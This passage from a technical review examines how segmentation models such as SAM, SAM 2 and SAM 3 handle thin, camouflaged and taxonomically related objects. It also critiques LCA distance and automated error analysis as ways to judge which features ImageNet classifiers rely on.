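Cohen, Meivar and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Shape and Texture in SAM-2 via Controlled Texture Replacement*, argue that SAM has a shape bias instead, and *TextureSAM* (2025) makes the same argument. Cohen and colleagues say this bias makes SAM split up regions that belong together in satellite images and microscope images of metal, where texture marks the important boundaries. The claims of shape bias and texture bias may be compatible, because they concern different choices. A model could outline every stone in a gravel path instead of the whole path,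 and still follow a change of texture rather than a drawn line.

### Thin branches

*Quantifying the Limits of Segmentation Foundation Models* (Zhang, Konz and colleagues, 2024) tested SAM, SAM 2 and HQ-SAM, a version of SAM adapted for thin structures. Earlier work had found an average IoU of about 0.05 for retinal blood vessels and 0.2 for roads in satellite images. Both structures branch, so branching alone could not explain the difference.

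Their main measure of how tree-like an object is, the contour pixel rate, is the share of its pixels that lie near its edge:

$$\text{CPR} = \frac{|C|}{|F|}$$

Here $F$ is the set of the object's pixels, and $C$ is the set of those less than five steps from a pixel outside the object. A solid square 100 pixels wide has a rate of 15%. A line up to eight pixels wide has a rate of 100%, because all its pixels are in $C$.

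A second measure, DoGD, compares how much the image varies at two scales. It slides a window across the correct mask and calculates $1-p^2-(1-p)^2$ at each position, where $p$ is the share of the window that the object fills. The result is 0 if the window contains only object or only background, and 0.5 if it contains equal amounts of both. DoGD is the standard deviation of these results for 127-pixel-wide windows minus the standard deviation for 3-pixel-wide windows. Dense branches have a low DoGD because small windows differ greatly from one another, while large ones all contain a similar mixture.

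The researchers first cut shapes from vessel and road masks and filled the shapes and their backgrounds with random textures. They gave the models a tight box around each shape, repeated the test with seven pairs of textures and combined the masks by majority vote. Accuracy generally fell as the contour pixel rate rose. The average rank correlation between the rate and IoU was −0.92, where −1 would mean that every increase in the rate came with a lower score. The average correlation between DoGD and IoU was 0.84.

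The next tests used real and realistic images. The table gives average rank correlations for two sizes of each of the three models. MOSE is a set of crowded or camouflaged video scenes, DIS contains finely detailed objects, and Plittersdorf shows deer filmed by camera traps. The last column is for a measure of contrast, explained below.

| | Contour pixel rate and IoU | Contrast and IoU |
|---|---|---|
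| MOSE | −0.94 | 0.82 |
| Fences | −0.86 | 0.86 |
| Branches | −0.84 | 0.70 |
| Logs | −0.82 | 0.38 |
| DIS | −0.69 | – |
| Hangers | −0.61 | 0.83 |
| Antennas | −0.30 | 0.60 |
| Wires | −0.22 | 0.68 |
| Plittersdorf | – | 0.32 |

The paper reports an average correlation strength of 0.79 for the contour pixel rate, but this excludes antennas and wires, which the researchers judged to vary too little in how tree-like they are. Including them lowers the average to 0.66. The researchers also averaged objects in small groups before calculating the correlations, so the relationship may be weaker for single objects.

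The strong result for logs, which are hardly tree-like, suggests that the correlation may partly reflect object size. The contour pixel rate is high for any small object. A solid square 20 pixels wide has a rate of 64%, compared with 15% for the larger square.

The same boundary error also lowers IoU more for thin objects. If a mask extends one pixel too far on every side, the IoU is 0.96 for the 100-pixel square but 0.67 for a long line four pixels wide. A model that placed every edge equally well would still show a negative correlation.

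These effects probably don't explain the whole result. SAM typically filled in the spaces between dense branches, which is a much worse error than drawing each branch slightly too thick. It did this less when thin branches were far apart. Other models, trained from scratch on some of the same datasets, did not get sharply worse on tree-like objects, so the images can't be impossible to segment.

Yixin Zhang and colleagues suggest that SAM mistakes dense branches for the texture of a larger, simpler object. Its encoder divides the image into square patches, and a patch of dense branches contains many edges but little of the object's interior. They also suspect that SAM's training photographs contained few such objects. SAM itself drew the dataset's 1.1 billion masks from a grid of points on each of 11 million photographs, and Meta kept only masks that were stable and had high confidence scores.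 This filter may have worsened any such shortage, because it would tend to remove objects that SAM already segmented poorly.

The researchers fine-tuned SAM on up to 1,024 images, chosen in some trials for being especially tree-like. Average IoU improved, but tree-like objects still scored lower than others, even among the images used for fine-tuning. The researchers call this a fundamental limitation, but they trained only the mask decoder, not the image encoder. If the encoder has already merged the branches into a texture, a better decoder may be unable to separate them. The experiment doesn't show that training the whole model would fail.

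### Objects that match their background

To measure contrast, the same team took features from the first layer of a convolutional network, which responds to simple edges and textures. They trained a linear classifier to tell points on the object from points just outside it. High accuracy means the object's texture stands out. The last column of the table shows that SAM and its relatives generally did better on such objects. The link was weak for the deer, many of which appear in poor light.

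A more controlled experiment used 484 objects from ordinary photographs. The researchers cut out each object, filled the gap with generated background and put the object back, either unchanged or distorted. They then used style transfer to apply one texture to the whole picture at eight strengths. As the object and background became more alike, SAM's masks got worse.

SAM did best on the distorted objects and worst on the unchanged ones. If unusual shapes were the main difficulty, the order should have been reversed. But the distortion also changed the objects' texture, which probably made them easier to separate from the background. The result is therefore evidence that contrast was important in this test, but it doesn't show that shape has no effect.

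### Do SAM 2 and SAM 3 improve the outlines?

The later versions are better on average. Carion and colleagues compared all three on 37 datasets, using each additional click to correct the previous mask. The table gives the average IoU.

| | 1 click | 3 clicks | 5 clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 58.5% | 77.0% | 82.1% |
| SAM 2.1 | 66.4% | 80.3% | 84.3% |
| SAM 3 | 66.1% | 81.3% | 85.1% |

Most of the improvement came with SAM 2.1, and the gap between versions narrows as the user adds clicks. SAM's first mask often covered a different object from the one the user meant, and a second or third click corrects this in any version.

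An average over 37 datasets doesn't show whether segmentation of the difficult objects improved. In the test with vessel and road shapes, the correlation between contour pixel rate and IoU was −0.90 and −0.91 for two sizes of SAM 2, and −0.93 for both sizes of SAM. A correlation can stay the same while every score rises, so SAM 2 may have segmented the vessels better than SAM did, but it still segmented them less accurately than simpler shapes. The study predates SAM 3.

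### Is the wing inside the bird?

When SAM returns one mask for a wing and another for the bird, the wing should lie inside the bird. This is a part-of relation, unlike the kind-of relation between "hummingbird" and "bird", but it allows a similar test of consistency:

$$\text{containment} = \frac{|M_{\text{part}}\cap M_{\text{whole}}|}{|M_{\text{part}}|}$$

If a wing mask covers 20 pixels and 15 of them lie inside a 100-pixel bird mask, containment is 75%. IoU is unsuitable for this purpose because even a wing mask entirely inside the bird mask would have an IoU of only 20%.

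SAM's training does not compare its three masks with each other, so nothing forces them to nest. CAST, the network that H-CAST extends, builds large segments by merging small ones. If each small segment goes entirely into one larger segment, the segments must nest.

*Learning Hierarchical Image Segmentation For Recognition and By Recognition* (Ke, Mo and Yu, 2022) compared the two models on PartImageNet, which has outlines of 11 kinds of object and 40 kinds of part. Neither model names its segments, so a separate model, OVSeg, labelled them. The table also includes an ordinary vision transformer whose features the researchers clustered into segments. Region scores are average IoU, and boundary scores measure how well the edges match.

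| | Objects, region | Parts, region | Objects, boundary | Parts, boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, largest version | 22.0% | 12.1% | 32.7% | 11.8% |
| Vision transformer | 25.3% | 11.7% | 10.9% | 4.6% |
| CAST | 29.7% | 13.2% | 22.3% | 6.5% |

CAST scored almost 8 points higher than SAM on object regions, though it was trained on about a million unlabelled images and no masks. It led by only about 1 point on parts, and SAM's boundaries were much better for both objects and parts.

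The region scores depend heavily on OVSeg. In one photograph of a person holding a fish, the fish left a fish-shaped edge in SAM's segment for the person, and OVSeg labelled the person "fish". SAM also outlines everything in the picture, while PartImageNet usually outlines only one object, so OVSeg has more chances to make such errors with SAM's segments. Even the vision transformer, whose boundaries were poor, scored higher than SAM on object regions.

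The comparison doesn't measure nesting either, because the researchers removed overlaps between SAM's masks, starting with the largest, before scoring them. This erased the information needed to check whether the original part masks lay inside the original whole-object masks. The result shows that CAST's segments were easier to match with named objects, but not how often SAM's mask for a part, such as a bird's wing, extends outside its mask for the whole object.

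### Dogs and dalmatians

SAM 3 allows a test that comes closer to label consistency. When prompted with "dalmatian" and then "dog", it should find every dalmatian both times, and the "dalmatian" masks should lie within the "dog" masks. No test of this kind appears to have been published.

The design does not guarantee a consistent answer. For each phrase, SAM 3 makes up to 200 proposals, each with a mask and a score. It also estimates the probability that the image contains the phrase at all, called the presence score, and multiplies the two:

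$$\text{final score} = p(\text{phrase present})\times p(\text{proposal matches}\mid\text{phrase present})$$

Suppose a dalmatian gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for "dalmatian" but 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for "dog". With a threshold of 0.5, SAM 3 would find a dalmatian but no dogs, even if its masks for the two words were identical. SAM 3 processes each phrase separately, so it has the same weakness as CLIP. A containment test should therefore also count the dalmatians for which "dog" returns nothing.

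Training does include the taxonomy to some extent. In datasets with a fixed list of labels, Carion and colleagues gave every object labelled "canoe" the label "boat" as well. They also trained SAM 3 on phrases that did not fit the image, many from nearby branches of a large taxonomy. For a grey Siamese cat, these could include "tabby cat" and "Chihuahua". They kept only phrases for which an earlier version of SAM 3 had wrongly marked the object. These steps should make consistent answers more likely, but they don't show how often SAM 3 gives them.

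### When the right word fails

*Adapting Frozen Promptable Segmenters to User-Defined Taxonomies via Few-Shot Proposal Learning* (2026) provides the closest published evidence on the dalmatian question. It tested SAM 3 on 13 projects, some with everyday photographs and seven with scientific images, using five phrasings for each class, including a synonym and a broader term. It measured performance with F1, which is 1 when a model finds every object and makes no false detections. On BBBC038, a set of microscope images of cell nuclei, the prompt "nucleus" scored 0.003, while "bright spots" scored 0.742. SAM 3 could evidently find and outline the nuclei, but it didn't connect them with the word "nucleus".

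This case was extreme, but in six of the seven scientific projects at least one phrasing scored exactly zero, which never happened with everyday photographs. In one project, a broader term scored an F1 of only 0.006, compared with 0.266 for the class name. That looks like the dalmatian problem, but the low F1 doesn't prove it, because the broader term may correctly match objects that the project didn't label.

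Carion and colleagues acknowledge that SAM 3 has difficulty with unfamiliar specialised terms, such as medical terms and aircraft types. Additional training on ten labelled examples raised its detection score from 15.2 to 36.5 out of 100 on a collection of 100 detection datasets, many of them specialised.

### Objects that are not there

Carion and colleagues tested whether SAM 3 could tell which phrases applied to an image, including phrases for absent objects. They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for random ones. SAM 3 scored 0.82 and people 0.94. If half the phrases were present, and missed objects and false detections were equally common, those scores would mean that SAM 3 was right 91% of the time and people 97%. The coefficient combines the two kinds of error, so it doesn't give the rate of either.

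In a series of shorter training runs, training on misleading phrases raised the score from 0.44 with none to 0.68 with 30 per image. In another pair of runs, adding the presence score raised the same score from 0.77 to 0.82.

*From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) altered an object in each image and paired a correct phrase with a misleading one. Across 2,146 pairs, models often accepted the misleading phrase. SAM 3's presence score helped in some cases, but not enough when the conflict was about what kind of thing the object was. Adding a language model that can examine images reduced the false detections. Each altered image has only one target, so the results may not apply to crowded scenes.

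The presence score could also bring back the feeder problem. Carion and colleagues designed it to use the whole image, because context helps recognition, so a feeder could raise the score for "hummingbird" when there is no bird. The individual proposals might not correct the error, because SAM 3 learns to score them only on images that contain a match for the prompt. Prompting SAM 3 with "hummingbird" on the photographs of empty feeders would test this.

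The presence score can also suppress correct detections. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) found that SAM 3 sometimes locates a camouflaged animal correctly but reports nothing because the presence score is too low. For example, a proposal with a score of 0.95 and a presence score of 0.3 gets a final score of 0.29, well below the threshold. A user who knows the animal is in the picture can restore the mask by setting the presence score to 1.

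## Do a classifier's mistakes reveal which features it relies on?

A classifier's mistakes reveal something about the features it relies on, but less than the best-known argument on the subject implies. In a comparison of 75 models, those with milder mistakes on ImageNet also did better on unfamiliar kinds of images. Most of the predictive value that mistake severity adds to ordinary accuracy comes from a single difference between CLIP-type models and the rest. The study also did not measure any model's reliance on backgrounds.

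### Ostriches on grass

Photographs of ostriches often show grassland, so a classifier can learn to recognise an ostrich by its long neck and legs or by the grass. Shi, Gare and colleagues argue in *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) that the classifier's mistakes indicate which features it uses. A classifier that uses the neck and legs will sometimes mistake an ostrich for a flamingo or crane, whereas one that uses the grass will sometimes mistake it for a lion or jaguar.

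The argument assumes that classes close together in the taxonomy tend to share core features, and that spurious features tend to link classes that are far apart. It also implies that models that make mild mistakes on ordinary photographs should do better on drawings than models that make severe ones, because a drawing of an ostrich, for example, keeps the neck and legs but may have no grass. If that is right, researchers could estimate how well a model will handle new kinds of image without collecting any.

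### LCA distance in bits

To measure how mild a mistake is, Shi and colleagues use a version of LCA distance based on the number of classes in each category:

$$D(y',y) = I(y) - I(a), \qquad I(v) = -\log_2\frac{n_v}{N}$$

Here $y$ is the true class, $y'$ is the predicted class, and $a$ is their lowest common ancestor. $N$ is the number of fine classes in the whole tree, and $n_v$ is the number at or below node $v$. Since a fine class contains only itself, the formula simplifies to $\log_2 n_a$, so the distance depends only on how many fine classes $a$ contains.

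Suppose a tree has 64 fine classes, including 32 animals, 8 of which are birds. If a classifier mistakes an ostrich for a flamingo, the lowest category that contains both is "bird", so the mistake scores $\log_2 8$, or 3 bits. Mistaking the ostrich for a lion scores $\log_2 32$, or 5 bits, because the lowest shared category is "animal". Mistaking it for a lorry scores the maximum of 6 bits. Each extra bit means the shared category is twice as large.

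Bertinetto and colleagues instead measure severity by the height of the shared ancestor, the number of steps from it down to the furthest class below. Counting classes avoids a problem with uneven trees, where some branches have many more levels than others. But it makes the severity of a mistake depend on which classes are on the list. For example, confusing two of ImageNet's 120 dog breeds scores about 6.9 bits if their lowest shared category is "dog". That is higher than the average score for mistakes by the ImageNet classifiers compared below, although most people would call this mistake mild.

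### Training for milder mistakes

Bertinetto and colleagues wanted networks to make milder mistakes, whatever features they used. They tried two changes to training. Hierarchical cross-entropy splits the probability of a fine label into steps down the tree:

$$p(\text{ostrich}) = p(\text{animal})\; p(\text{bird}\mid\text{animal})\; p(\text{ostrich}\mid\text{bird})$$

The penalty is a weighted sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, with smaller weights at lower levels of the hierarchy. The network therefore receives a larger penalty for confusing an animal with a vehicle than for confusing an ostrich with a flamingo.

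Their other method, soft labels, gives related classes a share of the target. If the true class is $C$, the target for class $A$ is

$$y_A = \frac{e^{-\beta d(A,C)}}{\sum_B e^{-\beta d(B,C)}}$$

where $d$ is the height of the lowest common ancestor divided by the height of the tree. A photograph of an ostrich then counts mostly as an ostrich, a little as a flamingo and less as a lion. A smaller $\beta$ gives the other classes more.

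The table shows results for a small convolutional network on 608 ImageNet classes. Severity is measured in levels of the tree, which has a height of 13. The last column counts correct labels as zero.

| | Error rate | Severity per mistake | Severity per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, strong setting | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| Soft labels, strong setting | 37.3% | 6.62 | 2.47 |

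Both methods made the average mistake milder, but the networks made more mistakes and the severity per image rose. Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, object that the average over mistakes can improve even if no individual mistake becomes milder. Suppose one classifier makes 10 mistakes of 5 bits each on 100 photographs, and a second makes the same 10 mistakes plus another 10 of 3 bits each. The second classifier's average is 4 bits, lower than the first's 5, even though it did worse on 10 photographs and better on none.

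Karthik and colleagues counted mistakes at each level of severity and found that networks trained to make milder mistakes made about as many severe ones as the ordinary network, plus many extra mild ones. When they averaged severity over all images, rather than only the misclassified ones, no earlier method significantly beat ordinary training.

Bertinetto and colleagues found that the average over every image rises almost linearly with the error rate, so it adds little information beyond accuracy. The average over mistakes alone adds more, but a network can improve it by making more mistakes.

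Karthik and colleagues also show that severity can change when the features stay the same. Their method leaves the trained network alone and picks the label with the lowest expected cost:

$$\hat y = \arg\min_k \sum_j C_{kj}\, p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the network's probability for class $j$, and $C_{kj}$ is the penalty for predicting $k$ when the true class is $j$. Suppose a network gives "rose" 0.40, "hummingbird" 0.35 and "duck" 0.25, and the penalty is 1 for confusing two birds and 2 for confusing a bird with a plant. The expected penalty is 1.20 for "rose", 1.05 for "hummingbird" and 1.15 for "duck", so the method predicts "hummingbird". The usual rule, which picks the most probable class, would have given "rose" from the same features.

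In practice, this changes few top labels. Karthik and colleagues prove that it cannot change a label with a probability above 0.5, and in their tests it reduced severity per image only slightly. Still, a mistake depends both on which features supplied the classifier's evidence and on how the classifier turns that evidence into a label.

### Seventy-five models on five test sets

Shi and colleagues tested 36 models trained on ImageNet's labels, from AlexNet to recent transformers, and 39 trained on images with text. Of those 39, 37 are versions of CLIP or OpenCLIP. For each model, they measured accuracy and average LCA distance on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then accuracy on five other test sets that use ImageNet's classes:

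- ImageNet-v2 contains new photographs collected in much the same way as the originals.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings.
- ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, toys and other depictions.
- ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.
- ObjectNet contains everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

Miller and colleagues (2021) had found that a model's accuracy on familiar images predicts its accuracy on unfamiliar ones, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". The table compares this predictor with LCA distance. Each figure is $R^2$, the share of variation in accuracy on the new test set that a straight-line fit accounts for.

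| | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet LCA distance |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 | 96% | 34% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8% | 82% |
| ImageNet-R | 2% | 78% |
| ImageNet-A | 1% | 70% |
| ObjectNet | 27% | 92% |

LCA distance was a much better predictor on four of the five test sets. Shi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-v2 is the exception because it looks similar enough to ImageNet for the same spurious cues to work. That fits their theory, but a simpler explanation could also account for the result. A network trained on ImageNet also learns how ImageNet's annotators chose among several possible labels, and ImageNet-v2's annotators probably chose in similar ways.

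The next table gives the figures for four of the models. CLIP-RN50's image network is a modified ResNet-50, and CLIP-RN50x4 is a larger version.

| | LCA distance | ImageNet | ImageNet-v2 | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 6.64 bits | 69.8% | 57.3% | 20.2% | 33.0% | 1.1% | 27.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.54 bits | 73.3% | 61.0% | 23.5% | 36.1% | 1.8% | 31.6% |
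| CLIP-RN50 | 6.33 bits | 57.9% | 51.1% | 33.2% | 56.2% | 21.8% | 39.8% |
| CLIP-RN50x4 | 6.17 bits | 64.1% | 57.3% | 41.5% | 68.1% | 38.4% | 50.4% |

CLIP-RN50 was 15 points less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet but 20 points more accurate on ImageNet-R. Its average mistake was also milder, but only by 0.21 bits, the difference between a shared category of about 93 classes in the tree and one of about 80. The ImageNet-A comparison is unfair to ResNet-50 because the collectors chose photographs that a network of the same kind had misclassified.

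These LCA distances are averages over mistakes, so the objection from Karthik and colleagues applies to them. Multiplying each distance by the model's error rate gives the average over all images, which is 1.75 bits for ResNet-50, 2.01 for ResNet-18, 2.21 for the larger CLIP and 2.66 for CLIP-RN50. These averages rank the four models in the same order as ImageNet accuracy, the predictor that LCA distance was supposed to improve on.

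CLIP's mistakes could be less severe on average even if it avoided none of ResNet-50's severe mistakes. On 1,000 images, ResNet-50 makes 267 mistakes and CLIP-RN50 makes 421. If 267 of CLIP's mistakes were as severe as ResNet-50's, the other 154 would need to average 5.96 bits to produce CLIP's overall average. CLIP could easily make extra mistakes of that sort because it never trained on ImageNet's exact class boundaries. It may recognise a terrier but confuse the breed ImageNet's annotators chose with a similar one.

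Comparing severity per mistake is still reasonable if the aim is to learn about features rather than to rank models, because it describes what kind of mistakes a model makes. But a lower average may mean that the model relies less on spurious features, and it may also mean that the model is worse at telling similar classes apart.

### The same comparison within each family

The 75 models belong to two groups that differ in their training data, their training method and how they choose a label. If LCA distance reflects the quality of a model's features, it should also be the better predictor within each group. Shi and colleagues report the within-group results in an appendix.

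| | ImageNet-trained: accuracy | ImageNet-trained: LCA distance | Image-and-text: accuracy | Image-and-text: LCA distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 | 99.6% | 97.6% | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 82.4% | 79.8% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 80.1% | 76.8% | 85.1% | 86.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 52.3% | 54.9% | 57.8% | 69.1% |
| ObjectNet | 90.0% | 90.8% | 94.5% | 93.6% |

The advantage of LCA distance almost disappears. On the four test sets that differ most from ImageNet, it does better in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four. Its only clear lead is for image-and-text models on ImageNet-A.

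Shi and colleagues describe LCA distance as a very good predictor within each group too, and the correlations are high, but within a group it carries almost the same information as ImageNet accuracy. Accuracy accounts for 97% of the variation in LCA distance among the ImageNet-trained models and 94% among the others, but only 17% when the two groups are combined.

The main new finding is that image-and-text models make milder mistakes than their ImageNet accuracy would suggest and also do better on unfamiliar images. As evidence for this, the study is closer to a comparison of two kinds of model than of 75 independent cases. Some of the 75 are also near-duplicates. OpenAI's RN50 version of CLIP is in both the CLIP and OpenCLIP collections, and five OpenCLIP models appear twice, once after epoch 31 and once after epoch 32 of the same training run.

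CLIP-type models make milder mistakes and are accurate on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, but this doesn't show that the same features produced both properties. The models were trained on far more varied images, probably including many drawings and cartoons, which could explain their accuracy on these datasets whether or not they avoid spurious features. Their milder mistakes could be a separate result of training on text.

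LCA distance may still be useful for choosing between models of different kinds as long as the pattern continues to hold, even if the explanation for the pattern is wrong.

### A simulation and its mirror image

Shi and colleagues illustrate their theory with artificial data in which they control the cause. The tree groups four classes into two pairs, 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. Every example has two useful features whose averages depend on the class.

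| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1 | 3 | 15 | 17 |
| Feature B | 1 | 17 | 7 | 21 |

Classes paired in the tree have similar values of feature A. Feature B separates the four classes more widely but puts class 1 closest to class 3, and class 2 closest to class 4. One classifier used A and the other used B, each with an extra feature of pure noise. The researchers then removed B from the shifted data to mimic photos taken without the grass.

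| | Error, original data | LCA distance | Error, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier using A | 32.9% | 1.005 | 32.0% |
| Classifier using B | 14.2% | 2.000 | 75.0% |

The classifier using B was more accurate on the original data, but its mistakes always crossed between the pairs. On the shifted data it did no better than guessing. LCA distance correctly picked the classifier that would keep working. (The error rates are too high for the amount of noise that the paper specifies. They fit noise with a variance of about 5 instead of 1, but this doesn't affect the comparison.)

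The result follows from the researchers' choice of which feature to remove. If they had removed A instead, the classifier using A would have been reduced to guessing, the one using B would have kept its error rate of about 14%, and LCA distance would have picked the wrong classifier. The simulation shows that the method works if the features that follow the taxonomy are also the ones that survive a change of setting. The dispute is over whether real photographs meet that condition.

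### Birds share the sky

Related animals often live in similar places, so a spurious feature can also correlate with the taxonomy. Many birds appear against the sky, for example, and the networks that Alsallakh and colleagues studied identified fish partly by the background.

In the 64-class tree, suppose all 8 birds often appear against the sky, as do 3 artefacts, such as a kite. A classifier that used only the sky would be equally likely to confuse a given bird with any of the other 7 birds or the 3 artefacts. Seven-tenths of these mistakes would have a severity of 3 bits and the rest 6, averaging 3.9 bits. The average mistake would be milder than mistaking an ostrich for a lion, even though the classifier ignored the bird itself.

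Conversely, a classifier that relies on core features, meaning those of the object itself, can make severe mistakes. It might confuse a killer whale with a great white shark, which have similar shapes because both swim fast, although one is a mammal and the other a fish. Confusing a zebra with a striped cushion would be an even more severe mistake, even though the stripes are part of the zebra.

Shi and colleagues' results give another reason to doubt that the taxonomy singles out core features. For datasets without a taxonomy, they suggest building one from a trained network. They average the network's features for each class, then group the 1,000 averages into 2 clusters, then 4, and so on up to 512. They treat two classes as close if they share one of the smaller clusters. If the network relies on backgrounds, classes with similar backgrounds would tend to fall in the same cluster.

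They built a tree from each of the 75 models and recalculated every LCA distance. The table shows the absolute correlation between those distances and accuracy on the shifted test sets.

| | WordNet tree | Trees from the models, average | Trees from the models, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
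| ObjectNet | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

WordNet did best, but all the other trees worked to some extent, including those from networks that did badly on unfamiliar images. On ObjectNet the choice of tree hardly mattered. These results make the method more promising for datasets without a taxonomy, but they weaken the case for the theory that LCA distance works because the taxonomy excludes accidental links, such as the one between ostriches and lions.

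Another limitation is that mistakes can reveal only the features that cause them. The network in the house finch test made few mistakes, even though it relied partly on a spurious feature. Spurious cues that work well on ImageNet are the hardest to find in ImageNet mistakes, and they may also cause the most trouble outside ImageNet.

### Training with the tree

If models generalise better when their labels fit the taxonomy, then making the labels fit should improve accuracy on unfamiliar images. Shi and colleagues tested this by fitting a new last layer to the features of existing networks. Along with the usual penalty, they used one that gives every class a weight according to its distance $d$ from the true class:

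$$w = 1 - \left(\frac{d}{d_{\max}}\right)^{25}$$

The network is penalised less when it gives more probability to the classes with high weights. They then averaged the new layer's weights with those of an ordinary last layer, which can improve accuracy on its own. The table shows the two steps separately, with accuracy on ImageNet-R for settings that didn't lower ImageNet accuracy by more than a rounding error.

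| | Ordinary last layer | Averaging only | Tree penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 31.9% | 32.7% | 32.4% | 33.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 36.5% | 36.6% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| ViT-B | 40.5% | 40.5% | 40.4% | 41.5% |
| ViT-L | 42.2% | 42.1% | 42.2% | 43.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 42.4% | 42.3% | 42.3% | 44.3% |
| Swin | 43.5% | 43.7% | 44.2% | 45.3% |

ResNet-50 gained 6 points from the tree penalty, but the other networks gained less than 1 point, and three of them gained nothing. Combining the penalty with averaging raised their accuracy by 1 to 2 points. Stronger settings helped a little more but usually lowered accuracy on ImageNet.

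It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the taxonomy. With an exponent of 25, a class at half the maximum distance gets almost the full weight of 1, and a class at 90% of the maximum still gets 0.93. When the answer is "ostrich", the penalty is therefore nearly the same for a flamingo as for a lion, and it mainly discourages the most distant classes. It also spreads the training target over many labels, much as the common technique of label smoothing does. Testing a version with the same amount of smoothing but no taxonomy would have shown whether the taxonomy mattered.

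Shi and colleagues' other trees provide a partial control. With the settings that most favoured unfamiliar images, WordNet raised ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.2 points, whereas a tree built from ResNet-18's own features raised it by only 0.5, so the taxonomy probably contributed something. On ImageNet-A, however, WordNet gave the smallest gain of the five trees compared.

The experiment also left every earlier layer unchanged, so no network learned a new feature. At most, the new last layer made better use of the existing features. An improvement in accuracy would be more convincing evidence for the theory if the researchers had also measured the networks' reliance on backgrounds before and after the change.

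### Sorting the mistakes of 962 models

A different approach is to work out the cause of each mistake. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2023) wrote a program to do this and ran it on 962 models. The program checks possible explanations for each mistake roughly in order of seriousness and stops at the first that fits.

1. The label may be right after all. The program accepts overlapping names, such as "tusker" for an African elephant, and the names of other objects in the photograph.
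2. The label may be a near miss. The researchers sorted most of ImageNet's classes into 161 groups that an untrained person could confuse, and the program looks for a predicted class in the same group as a correct one.
3. The photograph may show something similar to the predicted class that is not on ImageNet's list. In one picture labelled "coral reef", a model named a type of fish. The fish in the picture belonged to a related type that has no ImageNet label.
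4. The photograph may show an unusual example of its class, according to earlier annotations by experts.
5. The cause may be a spurious correlation. The program chooses this if the predicted class is absent from the photograph but often appears alongside one that is present. For example, a model labelled a picture of a ski mask in the mountains "ski", though it showed no skis.

Anything left over counts as an unexplained failure.

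The early steps expose a problem for LCA distance, because other objects in the photograph account for up to 60% of some models' apparent mistakes. If a picture labelled "ox" also shows a barn, "barn" is a correct answer, but LCA distance treats it as one of the worst possible mistakes. LCA distance would also count the fish on the coral reef as a severe mistake, even though the model had recognised a fish. Many large LCA distances therefore come from ImageNet's labels and need not involve a spurious feature.

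Peychev and colleagues' results support part of what Shi and colleagues found. Unexplained failures made up a smaller share of the mistakes of more accurate models, so their mistakes were less serious as well as less frequent. Among equally accurate models, those trained on more images tended to have fewer unexplained failures and more near misses. Peychev and colleagues suggest that these models recognise the general type of object in harder photographs but still fail to identify the exact class. This fits the idea that CLIP's lower LCA distance comes partly from additional mild mistakes.

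The results for spurious correlations, which involve objects that tend to appear together, are harder to reconcile with the argument about ostriches. More accurate models made less serious mistakes overall, but among photographs of artefacts, the share of mistakes that the program attributed to spurious correlations rose with accuracy, reaching about 15% for the best models. For animals and other organisms, it stayed roughly constant. A share can rise just because other kinds of mistake become rarer, so this doesn't mean that the better models relied more on spurious features.

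The program cannot test directly whether related classes share backgrounds. It labels any mistake within one of the 161 groups a near miss, and it excludes pairs from the same group when it searches for spurious correlations. If a model confused two similar birds because both were on a lake, the program would record a near miss rather than a spurious correlation.

Comparing the program's classifications with human judgement helps to fill this gap. In 2022, Vasudevan and colleagues asked a panel of experts to explain the remaining mistakes of two very accurate models, ViT-3B and Greedy Soups. The table shows how the program classified the mistakes that the experts attributed to spurious correlations.

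| | Near miss | Similar to an unlisted object | Spurious correlation | Unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-3B | 10 | 12 | 7 | 23 | 52 |
| Greedy Soups | 7 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 32 |

The program recognised only 15 of the 84 as spurious. Overall, it agreed with the experts on about 73% of the mistakes for which it gave an explanation, but most of those were near misses. Its figures for spurious correlations in the 962 models are therefore rough.

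For both models, about a fifth of the mistakes that the experts considered spurious were near misses, where the model had confused similar classes but the experts blamed something other than the object. The numbers are small, and the causes are partly a matter of opinion. Peychev and colleagues reviewed all 85 ViT-3B mistakes that the program and the experts had explained differently, and thought the experts' explanation was clearly better for only 32. Even so, the two sets of judgements give some direct evidence that a mild mistake can have a spurious cause.

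## Are these failures of concepts, of training data or of measurement?

These failures have several causes. Wrong and incomplete labels account for a large share of classifiers' apparent mistakes on ImageNet. They can't explain why a classifier changes its answer when a researcher changes only the background, which the training data explain better. It is harder to judge whether classifiers also lack human concepts, because a network can learn a concept and still not use it.

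Researchers have offered four explanations. All of them can be true of some failures, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Source of the failure | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut learning | Training rewards any feature that predicts the label | Networks favour features that are easy to extract, and fail when these no longer match the label |
| Different but real features | The user wants a human category, and training asks only for a match with the labels | Networks use whatever predicts the label, including patterns people can't see |
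| Faulty tests | Labels and taxonomies contain errors | Many mistakes disappear when people check the photographs |
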